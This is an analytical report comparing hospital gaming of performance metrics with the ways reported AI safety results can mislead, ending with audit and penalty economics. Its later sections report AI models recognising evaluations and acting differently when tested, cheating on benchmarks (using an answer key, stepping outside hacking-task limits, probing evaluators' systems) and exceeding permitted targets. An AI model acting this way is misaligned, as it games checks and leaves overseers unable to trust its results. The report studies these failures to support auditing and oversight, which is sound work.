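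When Dranove and colleagues looked only at bypass patients, they reproduced the reported improvement, with deaths within a year down by about one percentage point. But when they looked at all heart-attack patients, they found that healthier patients had more bypass operations and gained little from them. Among patients who had been in hospital during the previous year, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points from 9.4%, and repeat heart attacks by about half a point from 5.5%. Deaths in this group rose under one assumption about when the report cards took effect, but not clearly under the other.

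The report cards also did some good. Teaching hospitals took on more of the sickest patients, which suggests that some people used the information to find better care. The study covers at most four years, and Dranove and colleagues accept that the longer-run benefits could be large. But studies that looked only at people who had the operation could not have detected the harm, because it fell mostly on patients surgeons had avoided.

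### Shifting the timing or the category

Many scores count only events that fall within a time limit or category. A hospital can therefore improve its score by changing when an event happens or how it is classified, even if the patient's experience hardly differs.

Medicare's Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program gave hospitals a reason to improve their scores without improving care. Congress created it in March 2010, and from October 2012 Medicare cut payments to hospitals where too many patients returned within 30 days after a heart attack, heart failure or pneumonia. The maximum cut was 1% at first and later 3%. Readmissions fell, mostly before the penalties began, and researchers have argued ever since about how much of the fall was real.

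Part of the dispute concerns observation stays. A hospital can keep a returning patient in a bed "under observation" without formally admitting them, and the stay does not count as a readmission. *The Effect of the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program* reviews earlier research which found that observation stays grew too little to explain the fall in readmissions. But when *Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays*, a study of 8.9 million hospitalisations, counted them both as first stays and as returns, the fall shrank from 1.48 percentage points to 0.66.

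Hospitals can also lower their adjusted readmission rate by recording more diagnoses. Medicare compares a hospital's readmissions with the number it would expect given how ill the patients are. Suppose the average readmission rate is 20%, and a hospital readmits 20 of its 100 patients when Medicare expects 20. Its adjusted rate is 20% × 20/20, or 20%. If the hospital records more diagnoses and the expected number rises to 22, the adjusted rate drops to 20% × 20/22, or 18.2%, although the same 20 people came back. *Hospital readmission reduction*, from the University of Michigan, attributed 63% of the reported improvement to the way hospitals coded diagnoses.

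*Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare's Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions* (Ody, Msall and colleagues, 2019) traces a rise in recorded diagnoses that looks like upcoding to a longer claim form, not to gaming by hospitals. Until the end of 2010, the electronic form had room for only nine or ten diagnoses. CMS then introduced one with room for 25. In November 2010, 81% of admissions had nine or ten diagnoses, and by January 2011, 70% had eleven or more. Counting only the first nine diagnoses shrank the extra fall in adjusted readmissions by 48%, from 1.04 points a year to 0.54.

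Other evidence indicates that care did improve. MedPAC (2018) reported that raw readmission rates, which extra diagnoses cannot affect, fell faster for the conditions covered by the penalties than for others. Ody and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that the penalised conditions started with higher rates, so the same proportional fall is larger in percentage points. When they allowed for this, they found no difference between the penalised conditions and the comparison groups. They concluded that the programme either did nothing or reduced readmissions everywhere by about half as much as earlier studies had suggested.

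Gupta (2021), in *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals*, compared hospitals that had more to lose from the penalties with hospitals that had less. Gupta estimated that hospitals' responses to the penalties explain two-thirds of the fall in readmissions, and found that deaths from heart attacks fell too. Gupta attributed about half of the fall in readmissions to better care and the rest to hospitals being choosier about which returning patients they admitted. Hsuan, Carr and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of Hospital Readmissions From the Emergency Department*, found signs of the same behaviour. After the programme began, emergency departments readmitted fewer returning patients, including some with conditions that usually call for admission.

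Gupta's design is the most convincing on whether the penalties changed anything, because all hospitals got the new claim form at about the same time, whatever penalty they faced. The estimates also seem to disagree less than the argument about them suggests. Correcting for any one of observation stays, extra diagnoses or choosier admission leaves about half of the original fall. But these corrections remove different things and may partly add up, so the real improvement could be less than half of that fall.

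### Landing just inside a threshold

English hospitals and ambulance services had to reach a pass mark, which makes their case closer to an AI developer's. From 2001 the government gave each NHS organisation in England a yearly star rating based mainly on a few key targets. Managers of organisations that did badly risked being publicly shamed and fired.

From 1996, ambulance services were supposed to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Some were managing only 40%, but once the target counted towards their star ratings, even the worst service reached nearly 70%. An official inspection found that a third of services had "corrected" some response times to below eight minutes. The number of calls normally falls smoothly as response times get longer, but these corrections left a spike at eight minutes and a gap just after it. Services could also choose which calls to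 count as life-threatening, and the share ranged from under 10% to over 50%.

Emergency departments had four hours to treat patients and then admit them, transfer them or send them home. Some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of meeting the limit, which delayed the start of the clock and tied up the ambulances. Others brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring. By 2004–05, official figures showed 96% of patients finishing within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a survey said they had.

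*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) found that the four-hour target saved lives. It used the distribution of waiting times away from the four-hour limit to estimate how long patients would have waited without the target. Patients affected by the target waited 21 minutes less on average, and 14% fewer of them died within 30 days. The waiting times come from the hospitals, but the deaths come from official mortality statistics, which hospital managers cannot adjust.

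The target distorted care as well. Doctors admitted more patients just to meet the time limit, and Gruber and colleagues call many of these admissions placeholders because the patients received hardly any further treatment. When they compared groups of patients, deaths had fallen most where waits had shortened most, and the fall did not vary with how much admissions had risen. The shorter waits, rather than the extra admissions, therefore probably saved lives. This analysis assumes that staff did not choose healthier patients to treat faster, and the researchers found little difference in the patient characteristics they could check. The Institute for Fiscal Studies put the benefit at around 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13 alone, at a cost per year of healthy life similar to that of treatments the NHS routinely funds.

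### Moving effort to what is measured

The eye department of one large English hospital met its target for seeing new patients on time by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. According to a parliamentary report that Bevan and Hood cite, 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result, and the true number was probably higher. The waiting times the hospital reported for new patients could still have been accurate.

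Economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained this problem in 1991 with a multitask model, in which a worker has several tasks but the employer can measure only some of them. If the employer rewards the measured tasks, the worker gives up reward by spending time on the others, so effort shifts toward the measured tasks even if the worker cares about all of them.

Imagine an eye clinic with ten sessions a week to divide between new patients and follow-ups. Giving x sessions to either task produces 20x − x² units of benefit to patients, so each extra session helps less than the one before. The clinic sees six new patients per session. It cares about its patients, but also about a bonus for each new-patient session, which the table values in the same units as patients' benefit:

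| Bonus per new-patient session | New-patient sessions | Follow-up sessions | New patients seen (the score) | Total benefit to patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 30 | 150 |
| 12 | 8 | 2 | 48 | 132 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 60 | 100 |

With the largest bonus, the score doubles while patients lose a third of the benefit. This result depends on the clinic being limited to ten sessions. If the bonus led it to add two new-patient sessions and keep all five follow-ups, the total benefit would rise to 166. This may partly explain why the same kind of target could lead to patients losing their sight in one department and save lives in another.

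The economist Charles Goodhart gave the most famous statement of the underlying problem when writing about the British government's attempts to control inflation through money supply targets. Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people start using it as a means of control. In the clinic, the number of new patients seen could be a good guide to the quality of care until a bonus depended on it.

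### What gaming leaves in the data

Bunching, a pile-up of results just inside a limit, is the easiest trace to see. Suppose an ambulance service with an eight-minute target would normally have 80 calls that take seven to eight minutes and 70 that take eight to nine. If its log contains 115 and 35 instead, about 35 calls have probably moved from just over the target to just under it. You can't tell from the log whether the crews drove faster or someone changed the times. Some of the emergency departments' large spike at four hours came from care that really was quicker. Bunching also takes many results to detect. Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49% on a test where xAI's limit was 50%, but that is a single result and could easily be honest.

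When a hospital relabels infections caught there as present on admission, one count falls and the other rises, which can leave an unusual ratio between them. Bayati suggested to Waikar that Medicare audit hospitals that report many infections on admission for each one caught in hospital. A high ratio is a reason to check the records, but it doesn't prove miscoding, since some hospitals treat many patients who arrive already infected. Failing to report infections caught in hospital also raises the ratio, but a hospital that omits the same share of both kinds will look normal.

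A sudden jump when a rule changes can also be a sign of gaming. Dafny's study found that hospitals recorded more complications once Medicare paid more for them. But the longer claim form caused an equally sudden jump in recorded diagnoses without any gaming, so investigators need to know what else changed on the same date, including the forms and software.

When a hospital moves effort from unmeasured care to measured care, the score may show no sign of it. At the eye department, incident forms that staff filled in for all patients revealed the harm.

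## In what ways can a reported AI safety result mislead?

AI developers benefit from high scores when they market a model to customers and investors, but under safety rules they benefit from low scores on tests of dangerous abilities such as hacking. Most documented cases of misleading results come from marketing, because outsiders can rerun many maths and coding tests on a public model. These cases still matter for safety, since a company that can pick its best score for an advertisement could use the same method to report the least alarming score in a system card.

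Marketing also limits how far a company can understate some abilities. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it advertised a score of 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. That claim would have made it hard to tell regulators that the model was bad at hacking. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the first of its models to reach that level. Few customers pay for a model that knows how to make nerve agents, so marketing doesn't limit understatement in tests for chemical weapons.

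### Putting the wrong label on a result

An AI developer can mislead readers by testing one version of a model and using the score to promote another. Similarly, hospitals could lower their reported infection rates by recording infections caught on the ward as ones patients arrived with.

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 and advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The score came from a different version of Maverick than the one it released. Meta partly disclosed this in its announcement by attributing the score to "an experimental chat version", but LMArena's operators wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised this version to please human voters (both quoted in Willison, 2025).

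LMArena then scored the downloadable version, which ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to TechEDT's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Meta replied that it experiments with many versions, and Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised ones. Meta also denied boosting its scores. But in January 2026 its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, told the *Financial Times* that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as The Decoder reports. LeCun was leaving to start a rival company and criticised Meta throughout the interview. His statement is still unusually direct evidence of intent, and it fits LMArena's account.

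OpenAI's o3 is a milder case. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 could solve more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test on which the next-best model had solved 2%. Epoch AI, the research institute that runs the test, published its own results on 18 April 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). The released model solved about 10%, according to Dataconomy. OpenAI replied that it had optimised the released version for cost, speed and everyday use, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised*. Its chief research officer had said in December that the 25% required "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning a lot of computing time per problem, and OpenAI had published a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's. The headline figure was careless, but OpenAI had disclosed enough for an attentive reader to discount it.

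A mismatch between the tested and released versions of a model is more dangerous when the released version is more capable. Gallagher suspected that this had happened when Google cited Gemini 3 Pro's safety tests for its updated Deep Think mode. Gallagher notes that Google promises in its framework to run new tests after "a material increase in performance", but outsiders cannot verify Google's claim that it ran any. The case shows that Google had an opportunity to mislead and that the public record is incomplete, but it does not show that Google tried to deceive anyone.

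Testers can also mistake a model's refusal to answer for an inability to answer. With its safeguards on, a model will probably refuse to explain how to make a chemical weapon. Testers who count that refusal as a wrong answer may underestimate how much the model could help someone who gets around the safeguards. Testing only with the safeguards off measures what information the model can provide, but not how easily the public can get it.

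Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, compared what companies reported for models from 2024 and early 2025. OpenAI gave results for o1 with safeguards on and with them off. Anthropic reported tests of "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without clearly defining the term, and gave no results with safeguards on. Google gave only results with safeguards on for Gemini 1.5.

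Bowen and colleagues also ran their own small test, which shows why it is necessary to measure both knowledge and refusals. GPT-4o and o1 each correctly answered 70% to 75% of a set of questions on potentially dangerous chemistry, so a report on knowledge alone would have made them look equally dangerous. But when the researchers turned the questions into realistic dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with 50% of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. Reporting only refusals would also have misled readers, because it would have put o1 in the same group as Gemini 1.5 Pro, which answered only 45% of the questions correctly.

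Nothing in this comparison suggests that any company chose its settings to mislead. OpenAI's Astra system card states whether the safeguards were on for several tests, so readers can at least tell which setup those scores describe.

### Leaving results out, or never producing them

A developer that makes little effort to draw out a model's abilities (elicitation) can truthfully report that it found no dangerous ones, just as a hospital that seldom tests for infections can report finding few. For example, the developer might set a low limit on how many tokens (pieces of words) the model may process during a task. Models use tokens to plan, try things out and correct their mistakes. A model that runs out of tokens halfway to the answer gets the same score as one that made no progress.

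The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, measured how much this limit matters. Its study *More compute, more capability* compares limits of 2.5 million and 50 million tokens per hacking task. With the lower limit, the most capable models completed 80% of tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours. With the higher limit, they reached the same success rate on tasks that take about 14 hours. One simulated network takes a human expert roughly 20 hours to break into, and no model managed it with a limit below 30 million tokens. Low limits cut off the longest tasks first, and these often matter most for safety. On a set of health-care questions, however, every model stopped improving within its usual limit, so extra tokens did not help.

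AISI had used the 2.5-million limit in its earlier work, when it estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. For models from the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper with the higher limit. AISI has no model to sell, so commercial pressure can't explain the earlier underestimate. Testers can evidently make this mistake by accident, which makes it hard to tell when someone does it on purpose. There is no public proof that a developer has deliberately weakened a test of a dangerous ability.

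OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes avoidable weak elicitation as "a measurement failure". If a score was still rising when the testers ran out of budget, OpenAI wants the report to call that score a lower bound.

Companies sometimes publish their results late, vaguely or not at all. Bowen and colleagues found no reported safety evaluation for DeepSeek's R1. Meta gave one vague sentence on whether Llama 3.1 could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI used o3 to run its Deep Research product after rating it "medium" risk, and promised to publish the system card later. xAI published its full safety framework six months after its own deadline, according to Gallagher. It is easy to prove that a report is late, but the reason is usually unclear. The company may have run no tests, run them badly or disliked the results.

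A system card published on time can still contain mistakes. OpenAI published Astra's on launch day. On 9 September, when people had been using Astra for six days, it expanded the section on alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend), adding that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable. On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions because it had configured the test wrongly. OpenAI lists these changes in a public log, which points to error rather than concealment.

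### Choosing which result to publish

An AI developer can test many versions of a model and publish only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena (later LMArena) let a few companies test versions privately and withdraw any scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 private versions there before the release of Llama 4.

Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose 27 versions all deserve a score of 1,400, but luck typically moves a measured score 10 points up or down (one standard deviation). The highest of the 27 scores will, on average, be about 1,420, two standard deviations above the true value. In practice some versions are better than others, so part of the winner's lead is real. Singh and colleagues confirmed the inflation with simulations and by entering private versions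 of their own.

Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, an AI company that competes on the same leaderboard, and that they began the study after noticing that the leaderboard showed Cohere's models to users less often than rivals' models. Testing 27 versions was deliberate, but the leaderboard's operators allowed it, and companies have good reasons to try out variants. The leaderboard misled readers because they could not see how many scores a company had discarded.

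A company could use the same method to stay under a safety limit. Imagine that a developer may not release a model that lies more than 50% of the time, that the model's true rate is 52%, and that each test run has a standard error of two points. A single run will fall below the limit about 16% of the time. If the developer runs the test ten times and reports the lowest score, it will pass about 82% of the time:

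1 − (1 − 0.16)¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

Published results can change after release, as they did when OpenAI launched Astra in 2026. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement. Astra's hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) was 4.2% in the early copies, 2% by 5:20 p.m. on launch day, and later 4.2% again. On a mathematics test, the score OpenAI gave for Anthropic's rival model Fable 5.1 dropped from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that it had made fixes so that the figures were its best estimates.

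Some of the changes helped OpenAI's competitors, such as two Anthropic models that gained between one and two points on a health-care test. Since the changes didn't all favor OpenAI, and OpenAI reversed several of them, haste is a more likely explanation than a plan to mislead. But Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, pointed out to Forlini that the system card doesn't give the number of questions in the hallucination test. Chance alone could easily halve the rate from one run to the next if there were 100 questions, but very probably not if there were 1,000.

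A developer can also mislead by choosing which accurate figure to report. The foundation that created ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, scored Astra at 99.9% with an especially powerful set of supporting tools and at 63% with the standard set. OpenAI advertised the higher figure. If the test had measured a dangerous ability, a developer trying to stay under a threshold would have preferred the lower one.

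Dropping a test is harder to judge. OpenAI retired two of its older tests for prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that a model reads) and explained in the system card that recent models had nearly perfect scores on them, which is a good reason. A company that decides when to retire its own tests could also retire one that its next model is about to fail, but OpenAI's case shows only that the opportunity exists.

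### Moving the pass mark

English ambulance services altered their recorded response times to meet an eight-minute limit. AI developers set their own limits, so they can make a result pass by changing the limit instead of the score.

In the clearest case, xAI deliberately and publicly exempted Grok Code Fast 1 from a limit it had set a week earlier, on the grounds that it was a coding model. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control is arguably greater for a model that writes and runs code by itself. OpenAI also deliberately read its own framework narrowly for GPT-5.3-Codex, although the framework's ambiguous wording is a possible excuse. Google's phrase "a material increase in performance" could cause a similar argument because it contains no number.

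In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that the company couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic announced the change openly, and Gallagher names no model that failed under the old policy and passed under the new one. Still, the same test result may not have the same consequence before and after the change, which matters to anyone comparing Anthropic's reports from the two periods.

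### Training for the test

The eye clinic delayed follow-up appointments to focus on the patients who counted towards its target. Similarly, an AI developer can train a model on material close to a test, so that the score rises faster than the ability the test is supposed to measure. This can also happen by accident, because questions and answers from public tests spread across the web pages that developers use for training.

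To measure how large the effect can be, Singh and colleagues trained models with different amounts of data from Chatbot Arena and tested them on ArenaHard, which uses similar questions. The win rate was 23.5% with no Arena data and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the training material. Companies collect more of this data when their models appear more often on the leaderboard, and Google and OpenAI had each received around a fifth of it. The experiment doesn't show what either company did with its share.

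OpenAI also had an opportunity to train on FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI explains in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 core problems and can see them and their solutions, except for a set held back for checking. Epoch AI admits that it had not been clear enough about this. There is no evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems.

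For Astra, OpenAI built a new version of ExploitBench from software flaws dating from June to August 2026, because it worried that its models' exposure to older flaws might have affected their scores. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 78.5% on the original test. Forlini found that OpenAI first reported Sol's score on its internal version, which appears to be this new one, as 5.5% and then as 11.5%. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, and the testing conditions may have differed, but the drop is so large that familiarity with the older flaws could well account for a substantial part of the original score.

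Safety tests have the same weakness. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, another AI company, in an incident involving a hacking benchmark. The incident inspired OpenAI to build a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its permitted target. OpenAI reported that Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra 0%. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, however, Astra still received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The larger improvement on the first test is what you would expect if OpenAI had concentrated on fixing the failure that inspired it, although the two tests also measure different kinds of behaviour. OpenAI later revised the system card to explain which tests it had built after training and how they were related to the incident.

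### When the model recognises the test

In all of these cases, people's choices affected the result. A result can also mislead because a model may behave differently when it is being tested. Medical billing has no close parallel to this problem, because a patient's chart doesn't change when an auditor opens it.

Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, compare AI models that behave differently when tested to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode. Volkswagen installed that software deliberately, but a language model could acquire similar behaviour during training without anyone intending it, and an honest developer would then publish a wrong figure.

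Kovařík and colleagues use a calculation to show why it matters whether a model can recognise tests. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a coding model is untrustworthy, and that an untrustworthy model sabotages 1% of its tasks at random. The chance that an untrustworthy model completes 1,000 tests without sabotaging any is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. A model that passes them all therefore has a less than 1 in 20,000 chance of being untrustworthy. But if an untrustworthy model can recognise every test and behaves well in all of them, it will pass as reliably as a trustworthy one, so the chance that the model is untrustworthy stays at 50% no matter how many tests the developer adds.

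*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) measures this distortion with the evaluation differential, which is the rate of a behaviour in tests minus its rate in ordinary use. In the paper's invented example, a developer's limit for covert misbehaviour is 10%, and a model passes because it misbehaves in 5% of tests. If the differential is −20 percentage points, the model's rate in ordinary use is 5 − (−20) = 25%, so it should have failed. The paper also proves that an average score can't reveal the differential. If half of the trials look like tests and half look like ordinary use, a model that always behaves well in the first half and never in the second gets the same average as one that behaves well half the time in both.

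To find out whether a model recognizes that it is being tested, researchers check both its writing and its internal activity for signs. Anthropic has a tool that translates this internal activity into text. Vishwarupe and colleagues collected several of the recognition rates for Anthropic's Claude models. The figures for GPT-5.5 come from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator whose results OpenAI describes in its playbook.

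| Model and setting | Where the sign appeared | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, one alignment test | What the model wrote | About 9% of transcripts |
| Claude, a set of software problems | Internal activity | About 26% of problems |
| Claude, a test of destructive coding | Internal activity | 16% |
| Claude, real conversations that users agreed to share | Internal activity | Under 1% |
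| GPT-5.5, a test for deliberate underperformance | The model's written reasoning | 52% of samples |
| GPT-5.5, comparison version of that test | The model's written reasoning | 0% |

These rates come from different methods and should not be ranked against one another. The comparison between Claude's tests and its real conversations is the most useful, because it suggests that the tool doesn't just find the signs everywhere. The figures for internal activity also suggest that models may recognise many tests without writing about it.

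Models are good at distinguishing tests from real use when researchers ask them directly. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) gave 12 models records of both. Each model's score was how often it rated a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The four open-source models scored between 0.78 and 0.81, and the leading commercial models also did far better than chance. But *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models very rarely wrote that they were in a test, and treats this as a lower bound. The rate clearly depends on the test.

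A model's recognition that it is being tested distorts a result only if it changes what the model does. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested led to more covert misbehaviour, and adding such reasoning led to less. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves. But GPT-5.5 did not underperform in Apollo's test, although Apollo had given it reason to think that high scores could block its release or lead developers to remove some of its knowledge. It answered at least 99.6% of the questions correctly.

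Some evaluators now decline to draw conclusions from their own tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions one that refused to give an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model so often wrote that it was in a test. Apollo reached a similar view of Astra, which mentioned being tested much more often than Sol did. In a passage quoted by Transformer, Apollo wrote that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about its alignment. OpenAI also acknowledges in the system card that test awareness limits what its alignment results can establish. The reassuring figures for Astra may be correct, but having an outside evaluator repeat the same kind of test would not settle whether they are.

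### When the model breaks the rules

Models also cheat on tests. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognized that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, then found and used the answer key. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that the model got around the test with the same skill the test was meant to measure.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, examines this in hacking tests, where a model must find a hidden string of characters without going outside set limits. AISI counts any step outside those limits as cheating, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone. Every model it examined tried to cheat in some runs. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates over 475 runs for each model:

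- GPT-5.4: 14.1%
- GPT-5.6 Sol: 12.6%
- GPT-5.5: 11.4%
- Claude Opus 4.7: 9.1%

AISI regards its cheating rates as lower bounds because it used another AI model to find the attempts and may have missed some. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than others. Asking the models about their cheating was not a reliable way to detect it, since they described it as wrong less than half the time. In one case, AISI had accidentally made a task impossible to solve, and the model tried to get into AISI's own testing systems from an outside internet service, setting off a security alert.

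These rates count attempts to cheat, so they don't measure how inaccurate the scores are. AISI's staff review the transcripts by hand before publishing a score, and to the best of their knowledge no model has cheated successfully in AISI's reported results. A developer that skips this review would publish inflated scores. On a test of a dangerous ability, inflated scores make a model look more dangerous than it is, which is usually the safer mistake. But the staff must then decide how to handle the runs in which the model cheated, and that decision can matter more than the test itself.

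METR (2026) ran into this with GPT-5.6 Sol. It was estimating the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. There were three ways to treat the runs with cheating:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
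| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

METR published all three estimates and considers none of them robust. For GPT-5.4, an earlier model, removing the successes that came from cheating lowered the estimate from about 13 hours to about 6, as OpenAI notes in its playbook. A developer that did the same analysis privately could choose the way of handling cheating that put its model on the favorable side of a threshold, and could defend that choice. An outsider who saw only the final number would not know that the developer had made a choice.

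### Which moves are proven, and how common are they?

The evidence is strongest for companies using one model version's score to promote another. Llama 4 is the only one of these cases in which a senior insider has described the intent. Companies have also indisputably published safety reports late, exempted a model from a limit they had set themselves, and chosen which of their private leaderboard scores to publish. AISI's experiments show that weak elicitation hides models' abilities, and several organisations have shown that models recognise some tests and cheat on others.

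Developers may have deliberately weakened a test of a dangerous ability, repeated one until the model passed, or trained a model to pass a particular safety test. This is plausible, since they have both the incentive and the opportunity, but it is unproven. Even if such behaviour were common, there would be little public evidence of it, because outsiders usually can't repeat these tests. Developers keep many of the questions secret, and the public version of a model has its safeguards on.

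For the same reason, nobody has a sound estimate of how often AI developers game their safety results. AI has no counterpart to traditional Medicare, which gave economists a comparison group for estimating upcoding. Nobody has a count of the tests that companies ran but did not publish, either. Gallagher notes that Bengio and colleagues found that outside assessments of whether companies follow their safety frameworks are still limited.

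Counting known cases of misleading results would be a poor way to compare developers, because it would penalise openness. OpenAI appears in many of these cases partly because it publishes detailed system cards, logs its corrections and gives outside evaluators access to its models' reasoning. DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation for R1, so nobody could catch it changing a reported figure.

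## How often must reports be audited, and how large must the penalty be?

An auditor with access to a developer's logs could find many of the faults that outsiders miss. But checking every figure in every system card would be slow and expensive, so auditors will leave many figures unchecked. Whether a company still reports honestly depends on how much it would gain from a false report, how likely an auditor is to catch it, and how large the penalty would be.

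### When misreporting pays

The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treats crime as an ordinary choice. (The essay first appeared in 1968.) People offend if they expect to do better that way than by spending their time on something else, so a higher chance of conviction or a harsher punishment puts some of them off. For a company that cares only about its average profit, the idea fits on one line. Misreporting pays if

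G > p × d × F

To deter a false report, the penalty F must exceed G ÷ (p × d), where G is the gain from the false report, p is the chance of an audit, and d is the chance that an audit finds the fault. Suppose a false report is worth $10 million, auditors examine one report in four, and they find 80% of the faults. The penalty must then exceed $10 million ÷ (0.25 × 0.8), or $50 million. If auditors examine only one report in eight, it must exceed $100 million.

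So making a company hand back its gain isn't enough. The penalty F would then equal the gain G, and misreporting would be profitable on average unless every report were audited and the audits never missed anything.

Becker also points out that, unlike fines, auditors cost money. If offenders respond only to the average penalty, a government can save money by checking rarely and punishing severely. But judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment looks excessive. A simpler obstacle for AI regulators is that lawmakers have capped the fines.

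### Why the check should be random

The formula takes the audit rate as given, but inspectors and the people they inspect react to each other. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, explains this with ticket inspectors on Munich's public transport. If inspectors checked everyone, all passengers would buy tickets and the city would have a reason to cut inspections, but if it stopped them altogether, passengers would stop paying. Any predictable plan gives one side a reason to change its behaviour. The game is stable only when both sides act at random, each with a probability that leaves the other nothing to gain by switching.

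Passengers gain nothing on average by skipping the fare when it equals the chance of a check times the fine. With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60 (both invented), inspectors should check 5% of passengers. The city gains nothing by checking when a check costs as much as it brings in on average. If a check costs €1.20, that happens when 2% of passengers have no ticket. Inspectors therefore need to check more passengers when the fare is higher, but the amount of cheating depends on the cost of a check relative to the fine. Cheaper audits would reduce cheating as well as save money, which is a good reason to make developers keep their test logs in a standard form.

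Munich's real fares and fines roughly fitted the formula for how often to check, but the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because regular fare-dodgers recognised the inspectors before any checks began. A developer that can guess which figures an auditor will examine has the same advantage.

An inspector can deter more cheating by committing to a policy in advance. In a model of arms control where inspections sometimes raise false alarms, Avenhaus finds that some cheating persists if the inspector decides case by case whether to inspect. If the inspector credibly announces a strict enough policy, complying becomes a stable choice for the inspected state. An AI regulator should therefore publish how often it will audit and keep secret only which reports it has randomly selected.

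Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, works out which reports are worth paying to check. An investor finances a firm but can see its profit only by paying for an audit. Without an audit, the firm's payment can't depend on the profit it reports, because the firm would always report whatever figure let it pay least. The best fixed rule for when to audit is an ordinary loan, in which the firm pays a set sum and is audited only if it reports that it can't pay. That report would excuse the firm from paying, just as a claim that an AI model falls below a danger threshold excuses the developer from stronger safeguards. Such claims therefore need more checking than admissions that a model is dangerous.

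Townsend then shows that random checks can improve on this rule, and calls the finding a major criticism of the fixed scheme. *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution* (Mookherjee and Png, 1989) reaches a related result for taxes: in very general circumstances, the tax authority does best to audit some reports at random and reward the taxpayers found to have told the truth. If honest companies receive a reward R when audited, misreporting is worthwhile only if G > p × d × (F + R), so a reward can partly make up for a low fine. A regulator might offer faster reviews as the reward. Offering fewer audits would lower p and so weaken the deterrent.

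### What the current fines could deter

This example uses a hypothetical developer with yearly revenue of $20 billion. A falsely reassuring test result lets it release a model a month early, which adds an assumed $100 million to its profit. The table gives the highest fine for one violation and the chance of detection (p × d) at which that fine would cancel the gain.

| Law | Highest fine for this developer | Chance of detection needed |
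|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million | Impossible: the fine is 100 times too small |
| New York, RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | Impossible: 100 times too small |
| New York, RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | Impossible: 33 times too small |
| EU AI Act | $600 million | 17% |

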